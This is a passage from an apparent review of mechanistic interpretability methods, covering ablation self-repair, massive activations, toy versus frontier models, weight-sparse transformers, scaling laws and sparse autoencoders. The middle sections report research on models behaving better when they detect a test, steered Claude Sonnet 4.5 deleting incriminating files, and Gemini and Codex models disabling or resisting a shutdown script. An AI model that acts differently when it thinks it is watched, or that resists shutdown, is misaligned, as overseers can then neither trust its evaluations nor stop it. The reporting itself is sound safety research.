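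Wang and colleagues had seen something similar in 2022 while studying indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. When they ablated the heads that supply the name, other heads began to supply it. They suspected the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages it to develop backups. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, because they had studied a model trained without dropout.

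*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the work to single attention heads, ordinary text and several families of models. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes there was hardly any, and sometimes the score rose above its original value.

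Part of this repair involves no reaction by any component. Before computing the final scores, a model rescales the residual stream by dividing it by a number S, which is proportional to the stream's length. A head that helps to predict the right token usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing it makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and every remaining contribution grows. For a head in the last layer,

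change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the original score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in scale has offset more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, although they treat the figure as a rough indication. They advise against overwriting a head's output with zeros because this can distort the scale especially badly.

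Much of the rest comes from small sets of MLP neurons that stop cancelling the ablated head, as in the earlier example. These neurons differ from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda took the tokens with the most repair and listed the ten neurons that contributed most on each. No neuron was in the top ten for more than 16% of these tokens, so a researcher could not explain the repair by identifying a few permanent backup parts.

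Rushing and Nanda also speculate about why components take over from one another. Perhaps the stream holds a draft of the final answer, which each layer refines. If one head fails to do a job, the stream still carries the signal that the job needs doing, and the next capable head does it. As evidence against this, they mention that induction heads, anecdotally, do not seem to be subject to repair. If that holds up, ablation works as researchers originally hoped on induction heads, the best-known discovery from toy language models, which would have made them a poor guide to how ablation behaves elsewhere.

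Self-repair shows that researchers had too simple a picture of ablation, but they did not need a large model to find it. Wang and colleagues saw it in GPT-2 small, and Rushing and Nanda measured it there and in Pythia-160M. The DeepMind team would now discourage open-ended exploration of GPT-2 small, but exploring that model revealed a problem the team still lists among the main obstacles to reverse-engineering frontier models.

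Networks smaller than these are less helpful. Rescaling should have the same effect in a toy model that includes it, but researchers often leave it out or treat it as a technicality. A network with no spare capacity may also have no backups, as Keane's ablations of ARC's 432-parameter network suggest. McGrath and colleagues wrote a toy model of self-repair with only two internal variables, but they built it to describe what they had already seen in the large model.

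### The privileged basis and massive activations

Researchers had also expected the individual coordinates of the residual stream to be interchangeable. Every component reads from the stream and writes to it through matrices. If someone rotated the stream by a matrix R, and multiplied each reading matrix W by the reverse rotation R⁻¹, the model would compute exactly the same thing, since

(W R⁻¹)(R h) = W h.

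In trained language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream have far larger values than the others, even though the stream should, in theory, have no privileged basis. This means that nothing should favor aligning features with particular coordinates.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah investigated the cause in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023) by training transformers under different conditions. They ruled out layer normalization's separate weights for each coordinate and the limited precision of computer arithmetic. That left Adam, the standard algorithm for updating a model's weights, as the most likely cause. Adam scales each weight's update separately, so it does not treat all directions alike even when the architecture does. The original reasoning about the architecture was sound, but it did not account for how developers train models.

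In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Chen and colleagues found a handful of activations that can be 100,000 times larger than typical ones. They appear in a few fixed coordinates, often at the first token, and their values hardly depend on what the text is about. They also cause a large share of attention to go to the tokens where they occur. Setting a few of them to zero ruined the model's predictions, but setting them to their average values did almost no damage, so they were acting as constants. A researcher who only set them to zero could easily conclude that they carry vital information about the text.

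Toy models have since reproduced much of this. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024), Guo, Pai and colleagues trained transformers with one to three layers on an artificial language. After most tokens, the next token depended only on the current one. After certain trigger tokens, the model had to copy the token before the trigger. An attention head was useful only at the triggers. Elsewhere, it attended to the first token, where it had little effect. The networks developed the same concentration of attention and the same large values in the stream, and replacing Adam with a simpler training algorithm reduced them. The researchers then found heads in production-scale open models that switched on and off in a similar way.

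Massive activations are good evidence for studying large models to learn what needs explaining, because nobody studying a toy model had predicted them. They give little reason to avoid small models when looking for the explanation. Once researchers knew what to look for, they could design a toy task that produced massive activations and use it to test causes with little compute.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

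Some behaviors, such as a model behaving better because it recognizes a test, are harder to reproduce in a small model. A network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers cannot do this, since it has no concept of a test and no other way to behave. Anthropic's work on this behavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the DeepMind team's main example of what capable models make possible. Nanda says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that researchers could not have studied it empirically a year earlier.

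Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an evaluation of 100 artificial scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior, such as deleting files that incriminate the model while nobody is logging its actions. Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned action in any of them. But in more than 80% of them its output referred to being tested, so its good behavior might have depended on detecting the test.

Anthropic looked for directions in the model's activations that might represent this awareness. It obtained four by comparing pairs of short prompts. In one pair, the first prompt describes the assistant as being tested in a simulated conversation, and the second describes it as talking with a user. Subtracting the activations at the end of the second prompt from those at the end of the first gives a vector v. During the evaluation, the researchers subtracted a multiple of v from the model's activations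 at every token, which pushed the model away from "testing" and towards "conversation". They took another ten directions from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into a large set of learned features.

Suppressing any of these directions made the model mention testing much less often, but the effect on its actions was less consistent. The most effective directions raised the rate of misaligned actions to 8–9%, while most of the others raised it to 1–5% or left it at zero. The DeepMind team's figure of roughly 8% therefore describes the strongest results rather than a typical one. As a control, Anthropic suppressed ten randomly chosen features with the same strength, and the model still took no misaligned actions. This makes it less likely that any large enough disturbance would have had the same effect.

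The results also depended heavily on the evaluation. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 always remarked on being tested, and suppressing this awareness raised misaligned actions from zero to only one or a few of the 50. In scenarios about financial crime, misaligned actions stayed at zero. Anthropic concluded that the model behaved well partly because it was aware of being evaluated, but that it had also improved in other ways. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios in the first evaluation and over 40% of those about sabotage. No direction raised the final version of Sonnet 4.5 above those rates.

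This is strong evidence that studying a production model can be useful before anyone understands it well. Anthropic could not have learned from a toy model whether its evaluation of this particular model was trustworthy. The evidence is weaker that the method measures how the model would behave if it believed the scenarios were real. The researchers adjusted the strength of the steering by hand to find the largest effects that left the model coherent. In one scenario the steered model deleted the files without reasoning about it aloud, and Anthropic acknowledged that the steering might have impaired the model's reasoning. Anthropic also could not rule out that some of the vectors combined awareness of testing with something related to ethics, though it thought this unlikely.

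Researchers can also train a model to show the behavior they want to study. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training model organisms that act differently under evaluation. The DeepMind team welcomes such work because it lets researchers study the question in open models, although the trained behavior may differ from the natural one.

The natural behavior has become more common in later models. Anthropic reports in its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than its predecessors did, and that it seems largely able to distinguish tests from real use in its internal representations. So far, Anthropic has seen only modest effects of this on the model's behavior.

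### How production models can mislead

Anthropic's difficulty in interpreting its own experiment points to a general problem. Researchers have no ground truth about what Sonnet 4.5 represents when it recognizes a test, so they have to judge a direction by its effects, and several directions can have similar effects.

Small technical choices can make matters worse. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses 204 prompts to find directions like Anthropic's in several models. It reports that activations taken from a fixed position often captured padding or an end-of-text token instead of the model's judgment, so the researchers had to choose the position separately for each architecture. Someone who missed this would still have gotten a vector, but it could have represented the wrong thing.

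Methods that describe activations in ordinary language can also mislead. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description. The description might mention reasoning about being evaluated when the activation contains nothing of the kind. It could still be useful, but the essay argues that usefulness is not the same as understanding. The DeepMind team would answer that researchers should test a description by using it to predict what an intervention will do. That catches many errors, but a prediction can come true for the wrong reason, as it would have if Anthropic's vectors confused awareness with ethics.

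Findings about one production model, even if correct, may not apply to another either. The DeepMind team investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished a series of math problems. The model's written reasoning suggested it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. Palisade Research, a non-profit, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that instruction. The DeepMind team could not find out why, because it had no access to those models' internals.

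The team accepts much of this. It considers today's models stand-ins for future ones and thinks most discoveries about them matter less for their own sake than as evidence about which methods work. Like researchers who favor toy models, it studies an available system to prepare for one it cannot study yet. The team prefers frontier models because it expects the first truly dangerous systems to look roughly like current language models, at least if they arrive soon. It grants that people who expect something very different have more reason to favor foundational work, but adds that they would still have to work out which results will transfer.

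## The case for working at several scales and testing what carries over

In 2022, before he came to favor production models, Neel Nanda trained and released twelve toy language models and published a list of questions for other researchers to investigate with them. He agreed that the goal is to understand real models, but thought that studying models with one to four layers could help in two ways. Researchers might find circuits that recur in larger models, as had already happened with induction heads. They might also learn how to reverse-engineer a model, including which concepts to use and which techniques to trust.

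Nanda was less sure that methods would carry over. Work on very small transformers had taught him to treat the residual stream as the central object, and that lesson seemed to hold in general, but some techniques that worked well on toy models seemed to work less well on other models. He guessed that enough carried over to justify a good deal of exploration, provided that researchers carefully tested how much. He called this an important scientific question without an obvious answer, and thought he would learn important things about transformers if he was wrong.

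Several of his questions compared models of neighboring sizes. For example, he asked whether and how adding MLPs to a one-layer model stops it from making mistakes such as "keep … in bay". He also suggested looking for a task that a model can do only with one more layer, and then finding the circuit responsible.

He earlier advised researchers to explore and then test how much carried over. By 2025 his emphasis had changed, and the DeepMind team he leads now wants a convincing reason before starting a toy-model project. Both before and after this change, he has wanted findings checked in larger models, which requires researchers to know what would count as finding the same mechanism again.

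### What it means for two models to share a mechanism

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), the cognitive scientist Sean Trott argues that the field has no clear principles for deciding which other models should contain a circuit found in, say, GPT-2. A model's mechanisms may depend on its architecture, its training data and the random weights it started from. Trott proposes five dimensions on which components of two models could correspond.

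| Dimension | What the components share | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job they do | Both models have heads that attend to the previous token |
| Positional | Their layer, or their relative depth | The heads are about halfway up both models |
| Developmental | When they form in training | The heads form after about 2 billion tokens |
| Relational | How they interact with other components | The heads supply information to induction heads |
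| Configurational | A region or structure in the space of weights or activations | The heads' weights occupy the same region |

Trott thinks only functional correspondence is strictly necessary to say that two circuits do the same thing. The other dimensions can strengthen the case, and they let researchers say precisely how two models differ.

To try out the framework, Trott studied "1-back" heads, which attend to the token immediately before the current one. They are simple and probably useful for predicting text, so they should appear even in small models. Trott used Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each size came in nine versions trained from different random seeds, which made 36 models in all. Trott ran each of them on ten English stories at 16 points in its training and scored every head by

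R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1),

where n is the number of tokens in a sentence and A(i, j) is the proportion of its attention that the head directs from token i to token j. In a four-token sentence, a head that puts 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 of its attention on the previous token scores 0.8.

The heads formed at similar times in all four model sizes. The highest score in each model began to climb at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation across all the models. The heads' locations were much less consistent. In the smallest models they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and the locations varied even more between sizes. There was some sign of a peak in the middle layers.

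Size had a modest effect. In larger models the heads formed slightly earlier, strengthened faster and reached a higher peak. Trott also correlated the models' training curves with one another. The correlation averaged 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes, and it was higher when both models were larger. Any two curves that start low, rise once and stay high will correlate strongly unless they rise at very different times, so these correlations are less informative than the fact that the rise came so early, and at nearly the same point, in 36 models.

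These results suggest that a researcher who finds such a head in a small model should look for its counterpart in a larger one by what it does rather than by its layer. But Trott measured only where the heads attended, not whether they affected the models' predictions. The models also all came from the Pythia family and were trained on the same data. Sun and Toneva found that a model's family predicted its method of identifying indirect objects better than its size did, so consistent results within Pythia are weak evidence about Llama or Claude.

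Trott considers the objection that automated tools may soon find circuits in any model, so nobody will need to generalize from one to another. Trott replies that researchers would still want a theory of which models resemble each other, if only to make sense of all the results. This is a good argument for developing the theory but a weaker one for studying small models, because reliable tools that cost little to run on production models would remove much of the practical reason to start with small ones.

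### Training transformers with few connections

Trott compared ordinary models, whereas Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained new ones at OpenAI to be easier to analyze. If superposition mixes a model's features together, limiting each neuron to very few connections should make the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

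The weight-sparse models resemble GPT-2 and mostly have eight layers. The researchers trained them to predict Python code generated by OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o base models. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then reduced the number kept over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A weight-sparse model can still be wide, because the limit applies to the number of connections.

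The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, they trained an on-off switch for each node, meaning each neuron, attention channel, and point where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. Switching off a node freezes it at its average value over the training data. The procedure looks for the smallest set of nodes that still does the task with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

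When the sparse and dense models were equally good at predicting code overall, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the dense model's. In the reverse test, which removed only the circuit, the model's performance collapsed.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP produces two signals at the opening quotation mark. The first is positive for either kind of mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the string is about to end, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second so that the model writes the matching closing mark.

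Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The researchers predicted that this method would fail on long lists, because two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02, which could fall below the threshold. The complete sparse model did fail in this way, and so did dense models of similar ability.

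This last result is the paper's best evidence that a sparse model can teach researchers about ordinary dense ones. The researchers predicted an unexpected error from a mechanism in the sparse model, then found the error in dense models. They did not trace the circuit in the dense models, though, so those models might fail on long lists for another reason.

For a given total number of weights, a sparser model has smaller circuits but predicts code less well. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights shrinks the circuits and improves prediction, but Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of comparable ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered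 zeros. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. They hope instead to build a series of them up to the level of GPT-3 and learn from it which patterns to look for in frontier models.

### Bridges to existing models

That hope depends on sparse and dense models working in similar ways. Gao and colleagues therefore tried to link a sparse model to a dense one they had already trained. They placed a "bridge" before each attention layer and each MLP. Each bridge has an encoder, which translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which translates them back.

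The sparse model and the bridges were trained together. One part of the training rewarded accurate translation between the two models. Another part used hybrid runs, in which the computation starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other. It rewarded outputs that matched the original dense model's. If this works, a researcher can find an understandable part of the sparse model, change it, and use a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model.

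The researchers tried this with a four-layer dense model. They gave it a string that opened with a double quotation mark, and in the sparse model they changed the signal for the quote type to "single". When they translated this change into the dense model, the probability of a closing single quotation mark rose steeply. In a second test, they tried to make the dense model treat a line ending in "return True" as if it ended in "while True", which would require a colon. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

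Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. The results cover two tasks, and the researchers chose the nodes by hand. They also trained the bridged sparse model to match the dense one, so the agreement between the models does not show that sparse and dense models would learn the same mechanisms on their own. A successful change suggests that the dense model uses the translated direction to represent the type of quotation mark, but the circuits around that direction could still differ.

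*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes an existing model's attention sparse while preserving its performance. On two tasks, including indirect object identification, the most important heads and connections in the sparse GPT-2 overlapped with the original's more than chance would predict, but only to a limited extent. The method aims to reorganize the computation rather than preserve it, so an explanation of the sparse version may not explain the original.

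### Doubts about the extracted circuits

In February 2026, Jacob Drori's *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reported an attempt to reproduce OpenAI's results with models trained on simple English stories. The attempt mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, even when size is measured in nodes. On two of three tasks, all the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, choosing between a period and a question mark, only two did.

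Drori then tested whether the models really used the circuits, and found several signs that they did not. One test used a nonsense task in which the circuit had to continue a phrase such as "when Rita went home," with "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. A normally trained model would not have learned to do this, but the extraction procedure found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy. The corresponding real task, choosing "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes.

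A simplified version of indirect object identification gave a more worrying result. In a sentence such as "When Leo was at the store, Rita urged …", the model should choose "him", to match Leo. Drori extracted circuits using only sentences in which the two names had opposite genders. A circuit can succeed on those sentences by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. The two methods give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model got 81% of those sentences right, so it must have been matching the first name. But many of the extracted circuits got almost none right, because they used the opposite of the second name, a shortcut the full model did not rely on.

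Part of the problem is the rescaling step that also complicates ablation. Once most of the model has been removed, this step can magnify a circuit's weak tendency towards the right answer. When Drori held the scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger. On the names task, doing so made circuits from a wider model generalize better but circuits from a narrower model generalize worse, so it is not a complete fix.

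Drori's criticism applies less strongly to OpenAI's circuits. Drori set removed nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Drori suspects in hindsight that averages would have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues had also acknowledged that their circuits would not pass the strictest tests of faithfulness. Drori blames the extraction procedure and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training is promising. One commenter on Drori's work explained that anyone who can freely choose which nodes to remove can pick errors that cancel out. The commenter suggested instead removing random or deliberately unhelpful subsets of the nodes outside a circuit, which a faithful circuit should survive.

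Another way around the problem is to avoid choosing a task at all. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a person could understand single weights across everything a model reads. They removed one weight at a time, found the places in the text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied and calculated

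recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight partly restored − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss).

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.002. Recovery is then 0.8, the fraction of the increase that was reversed. A rule passes if recovery is at least 0.75, restoring the weight everywhere else recovers no more than 0.25, and the rule applies to at most half of the text. The last condition excludes rules that succeed by applying to almost all of the text.

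The strictest test required a rule to keep working on ten new samples of text. The share of nonzero weights with a rule that passed was 15% in OpenAI's sparse model, 9.6% in a sparse model by Drori, 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture as Drori's, and 0.4% in a small Pythia model. Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they were also trained on the same stories. The comparison supports the claim that sparse training makes a model easier to understand, but most of the sparse model's nonzero weights still have no short explanation.

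Removing weights from a model after training may not have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports on image models pruned in this way. In one of them, the circuits had 3.1 to 8.7 times fewer weights than before. But the pruned models' circuits used a slightly larger share of the attention heads and neurons than the original's 7.3%. Whether these circuits count as simpler therefore depends on the unit. The same question applies to OpenAI's 16-fold figure, since a sparse model has fewer connections between any given set of nodes to begin with. Drori's count of nodes suggests that the advantage is real on some tasks, though perhaps smaller than 16-fold.

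### How far small training runs can predict large ones

Developers have long tried to predict the performance of large models from small ones, and their experience gives some idea of what can go wrong. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, studied scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and training data. The usual form is

L = E + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ,

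where p is the number of parameters, d is the amount of data, and the other quantities are constants fitted to experiments. E is the loss that would remain however large p and d became.

Lourie and colleagues found that scaling laws hold in models with as few as 4 million parameters, but only if researchers search thoroughly for good training settings, such as the learning rate. Many researchers had believed that the laws break down below about 100 million parameters. No law was visible with four combinations of settings at each size, but with 256, a law fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters accurately predicted the loss at 268 million. Small models are more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

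Predictions much further out were unreliable because, as a model grows, the terms with p and d shrink and the prediction depends more and more on E, which small experiments barely constrain. Lourie and colleagues had this problem when comparing two places to put a transformer's normalization step. One arrangement, called pre-norm, did better at every size where their laws were reliable. The other appeared to win eventually if each arrangement had its own value of E, but pre-norm stayed ahead if they shared one.

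These findings concern loss, and two models with the same loss may compute their answers differently. A mechanism could also appear suddenly at some size, or give way to a better one, and a smooth curve would not predict either change. The study still gives interpretability researchers two reasons for care. If a small model lacks a mechanism, the cause may be poor training settings rather than size. And a result that holds at 10 million and 100 million parameters is better evidence about a model with a billion parameters than about one with a trillion.

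Small models make it practical to check many cases. Lourie and colleagues estimate that one training run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million. Suitable sets of models exist, though few include several random seeds. Pythia is one such set. Diehl Martinez, Africa and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Research*, released another, with models of 11 to 570 million parameters trained under the same conditions, along with software for recording activations during training.

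### What a fair test must fix in advance

A researcher might want to test whether larger models, like the sparse model, judge how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over the text. If they were free enough to choose models, methods and examples after seeing the results, they could probably find something that looks like the sparse model's circuit. They therefore have to make these choices before looking.

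The researcher should start by specifying the claim. In Trott's terms it is functional, so the layer does not matter, but the researcher has to say what a component must do to qualify. It should attend to brackets, and changing the averaged signal should also change which bracket the model writes. The researcher should also state how much of the model's accuracy on such lists the mechanism has to explain.

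The choice of models matters as much. A test on one large model could fail because that model is unusual, so the researcher should name the test models in advance and include several seeds where they exist, more than one model family, and sizes between the sparse model and the largest target. Any small models the researcher trains need well-chosen settings.

To extract a circuit, a researcher also has to choose what replaces a removed node, whether to count nodes or connections, and how well the circuit must perform. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes models trained at five levels of sparsity with three seeds each. The researchers chose in advance which level they would extract their main circuits from, since it would otherwise be easy to report whichever level gave the best match. A researcher should also run the same procedure on a nonsense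 task, to show how good a circuit it can find when there is no real one to find.

Finally, the test needs examples for which rival explanations lead to different predictions, as Drori's same-gender sentences did. Long lists work here because a model that averages should start to make mistakes on them, while one that keeps an exact count should not. If a frontier model closes a nested list correctly after thousands of tokens, it is not relying on a plain average with a fixed threshold. The researcher should decide beforehand whether to count that result as a failure to transfer or to look next for an average that the larger model has learned to correct for length.

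## Whether the toy model of superposition describes production models

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) trained very small networks on synthetic features and showed that such networks can represent more features than they have dimensions. If language models do the same, researchers should be able to recover the separate features from the models' activations. They have tried this on models as large as Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and the results support the toy model's central idea better than its details.

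### How the toy model works

Elhage and colleagues start from an imagined network with one neuron for every feature, and ask whether a smaller layer can hold the same information. The input x is a list of n feature values. In a language model, one of them might be whether a token refers to Martin Luther King. The smaller layer has only m numbers,

h = Wx,

and column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction in which the layer stores feature i. The network then tries to rebuild the input:

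x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Here Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, b is a list of adjustable constants called biases, and ReLU again replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where the sum runs over all features and inputs, and Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

"Toy Models of Superposition" makes three main assumptions about the data: there are more features than dimensions, some features matter more than others, and features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. For example, most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King. In the basic version, each feature is independently zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

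Multiplying out the equations shows what happens to a single feature j:

x′ⱼ = ReLU(|Wⱼ|² xⱼ + Σ (Wⱼ·Wᵢ) xᵢ + bⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the signal. The second is interference, which every active feature whose direction overlaps with Wⱼ adds to the output. In m dimensions at most m directions can be perpendicular to one another, so a network that stores more than m features has to accept some interference.

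Without the ReLU, this would never be worthwhile. The loss of such a linear network behaves roughly like

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²,

with the second sum over pairs of different features. Storing another feature lowers the first part but, once the dimensions run out, raises the second by at least as much. The ReLU changes the second part. If only feature i is active, with value 1, the interference becomes ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)². A negative overlap now costs nothing, because the ReLU sets the result to zero, and a slightly negative bias can remove a small positive overlap too. The saving is only certain when one feature is active at a time. The sparser the features are, the more rarely several coincide, and the more the network gains from storing extra ones.

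### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, with two equally important features and a layer with one dimension, is easy to calculate. Each feature is active with probability p, and an active feature's value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

One option is to store the features in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1] and no bias. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If at most one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. If x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, then h = 0.5, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, and each is wrong by 0.3. In general, both errors equal the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two such random values averages 1/6, so the loss averages 1/3 when both features are active. Both are active with probability p², so the expected loss is p²/3.

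The other option is to store the first feature perfectly and always guess the second one's mean, p/2. The expected loss is then the second feature's variance. The mean of x₂² is p/3 and the square of the mean of x₂ is p²/4, so the loss is p/3 − p²/4.

At p = 0.1 the loss is 0.0033 for the shared dimension and 0.0308 for the dedicated one. Sharing gives the lower loss whenever p is below 4/7. Its advantage grows with sparsity because sharing fails only when both features are active. The dedicated dimension's loss is about nine times the shared one's at p = 0.1 and about 99 times at p = 0.01.

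The threshold depends on details of the data and the alternative to superposition. In a similar example from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), each feature is either 0 or 1, the network outputs 0 for the feature it drops, and the threshold is 1/2. The survey also shows that recovering the features depends heavily on the ReLU, because the best linear estimate of either feature from h explains only half of its variance, however sparse the features are. A linear probe can therefore do badly on a feature that a layer stores almost perfectly.

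Elhage and colleagues trained real networks on the two-feature problem while varying the sparsity and the second feature's importance. Depending on these two values, the networks ignored the second feature, stored it in superposition, or gave it the whole dimension. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp and broadly matched the calculated ones.

### How the features arrange themselves

With five features of varying importance and two dimensions, the toy model stores only the two most important features if the features are always active. When each feature is inactive 80% of the time, the model stores four, in two pairs whose members point in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

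To study larger cases, Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. Two opposite features of length 1 get 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 each. Three features at angles of 120° overlap by −1/2, so each gets 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The researchers trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and expected the fractions to vary smoothly with sparsity. They instead clustered at a few values, including 1/2 and 2/3, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. The features had split into small groups, each with its own regular shape and no interference from the other groups.

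Features arranged in a regular shape can't always be recovered. Shi and colleagues point out that the triangle stores any single feature exactly, but if all three features are equally active, their directions cancel and the hidden vector h is zero. No decoder can then distinguish that input from one with no active features.

When features tend to occur together, the toy model gives them perpendicular directions if it has room and places them side by side if it does not. With even less room, it merges them into one direction. Features that rarely occur together tend to end up opposite each other, where interference between them causes little error.

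Elhage and colleagues thought superposition would probably generalize to real networks, along with the mixture of neurons that respond to one feature and neurons that respond to several. They were much less sure about the geometry, some of which seemed "too elegant to be true".

### From the toy model to sparse autoencoders

If a layer's activations are sums of a few feature directions from a long list, recovering the list is a sparse coding problem, which mathematicians had studied for decades. Elhage and colleagues proposed sparse coding as one of three ways to deal with superposition, along with building models without superposition and combining the two approaches.

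A sparse autoencoder does this with a small network of its own. It turns an activation vector h into a longer list a, and rebuilds h from that list:

a = ReLU(Eh + c), ĥ = Da + d.

Each column of D is a direction, and each number in a, called a latent, is the amount of that direction in h. In the basic version, training reduces

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ aᵢ,

so the autoencoder has to reproduce h accurately while keeping most latents at zero. The constant λ sets the balance between these goals. If the toy model is right, the columns of D should approximate the feature directions Wᵢ.

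Mathematical results partly support this hope. Shi and colleagues note that, for a suitable set of known directions, a layer with a width of around k log(d/k) can store k simultaneously active features out of d, and an optimization procedure can recover them exactly. A single linear map that reads every combination needs a width that grows nearly as fast as k². But the exact-recovery guarantee does not cover a sparse autoencoder, which uses one linear step and a ReLU and also has to learn the directions. Reconstructing the activations accurately does not prove that it has found the right directions.

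In 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tried the method on a one-layer transformer. Its MLP had 512 neurons, and most of their analysis used a dictionary of 4,096 latents. A rater who did not know which were which found the latents much easier to interpret than the neurons. The researchers also had a language model describe latents and then use the descriptions to predict when those latents would be active. Some latents responded to something specific, such as Arabic script, that no single neuron captured.

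The next year, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They checked whether latents were active on the concepts they seemed to represent, and changed the latents' values to see how this affected the model's output. One latent was active on mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers set it to ten times its highest normal value, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge. Barez and colleagues date the extraction of features from models with billions of parameters to around this time.

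This was an impressive result for a prediction that began with a few invented features. The method found many directions in a production model that have a recognizable meaning and affect the model's output. It was less clear whether these were the features the model uses. An autoencoder is trained to find sparse directions, so finding some is only weak evidence that the activations really are sparse sums.

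The usual scores do not settle this. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues that kept autoencoders' directions close to their random starting points. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. An earlier study found that the text most strongly activating a random direction looks coherent about as often as the text most strongly activating a trained neuron. Interventions such as the one on the Golden Gate Bridge latent are stronger evidence, but they show only that a direction can influence the output, not what the model normally uses it for.

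### Where production models depart from the toy

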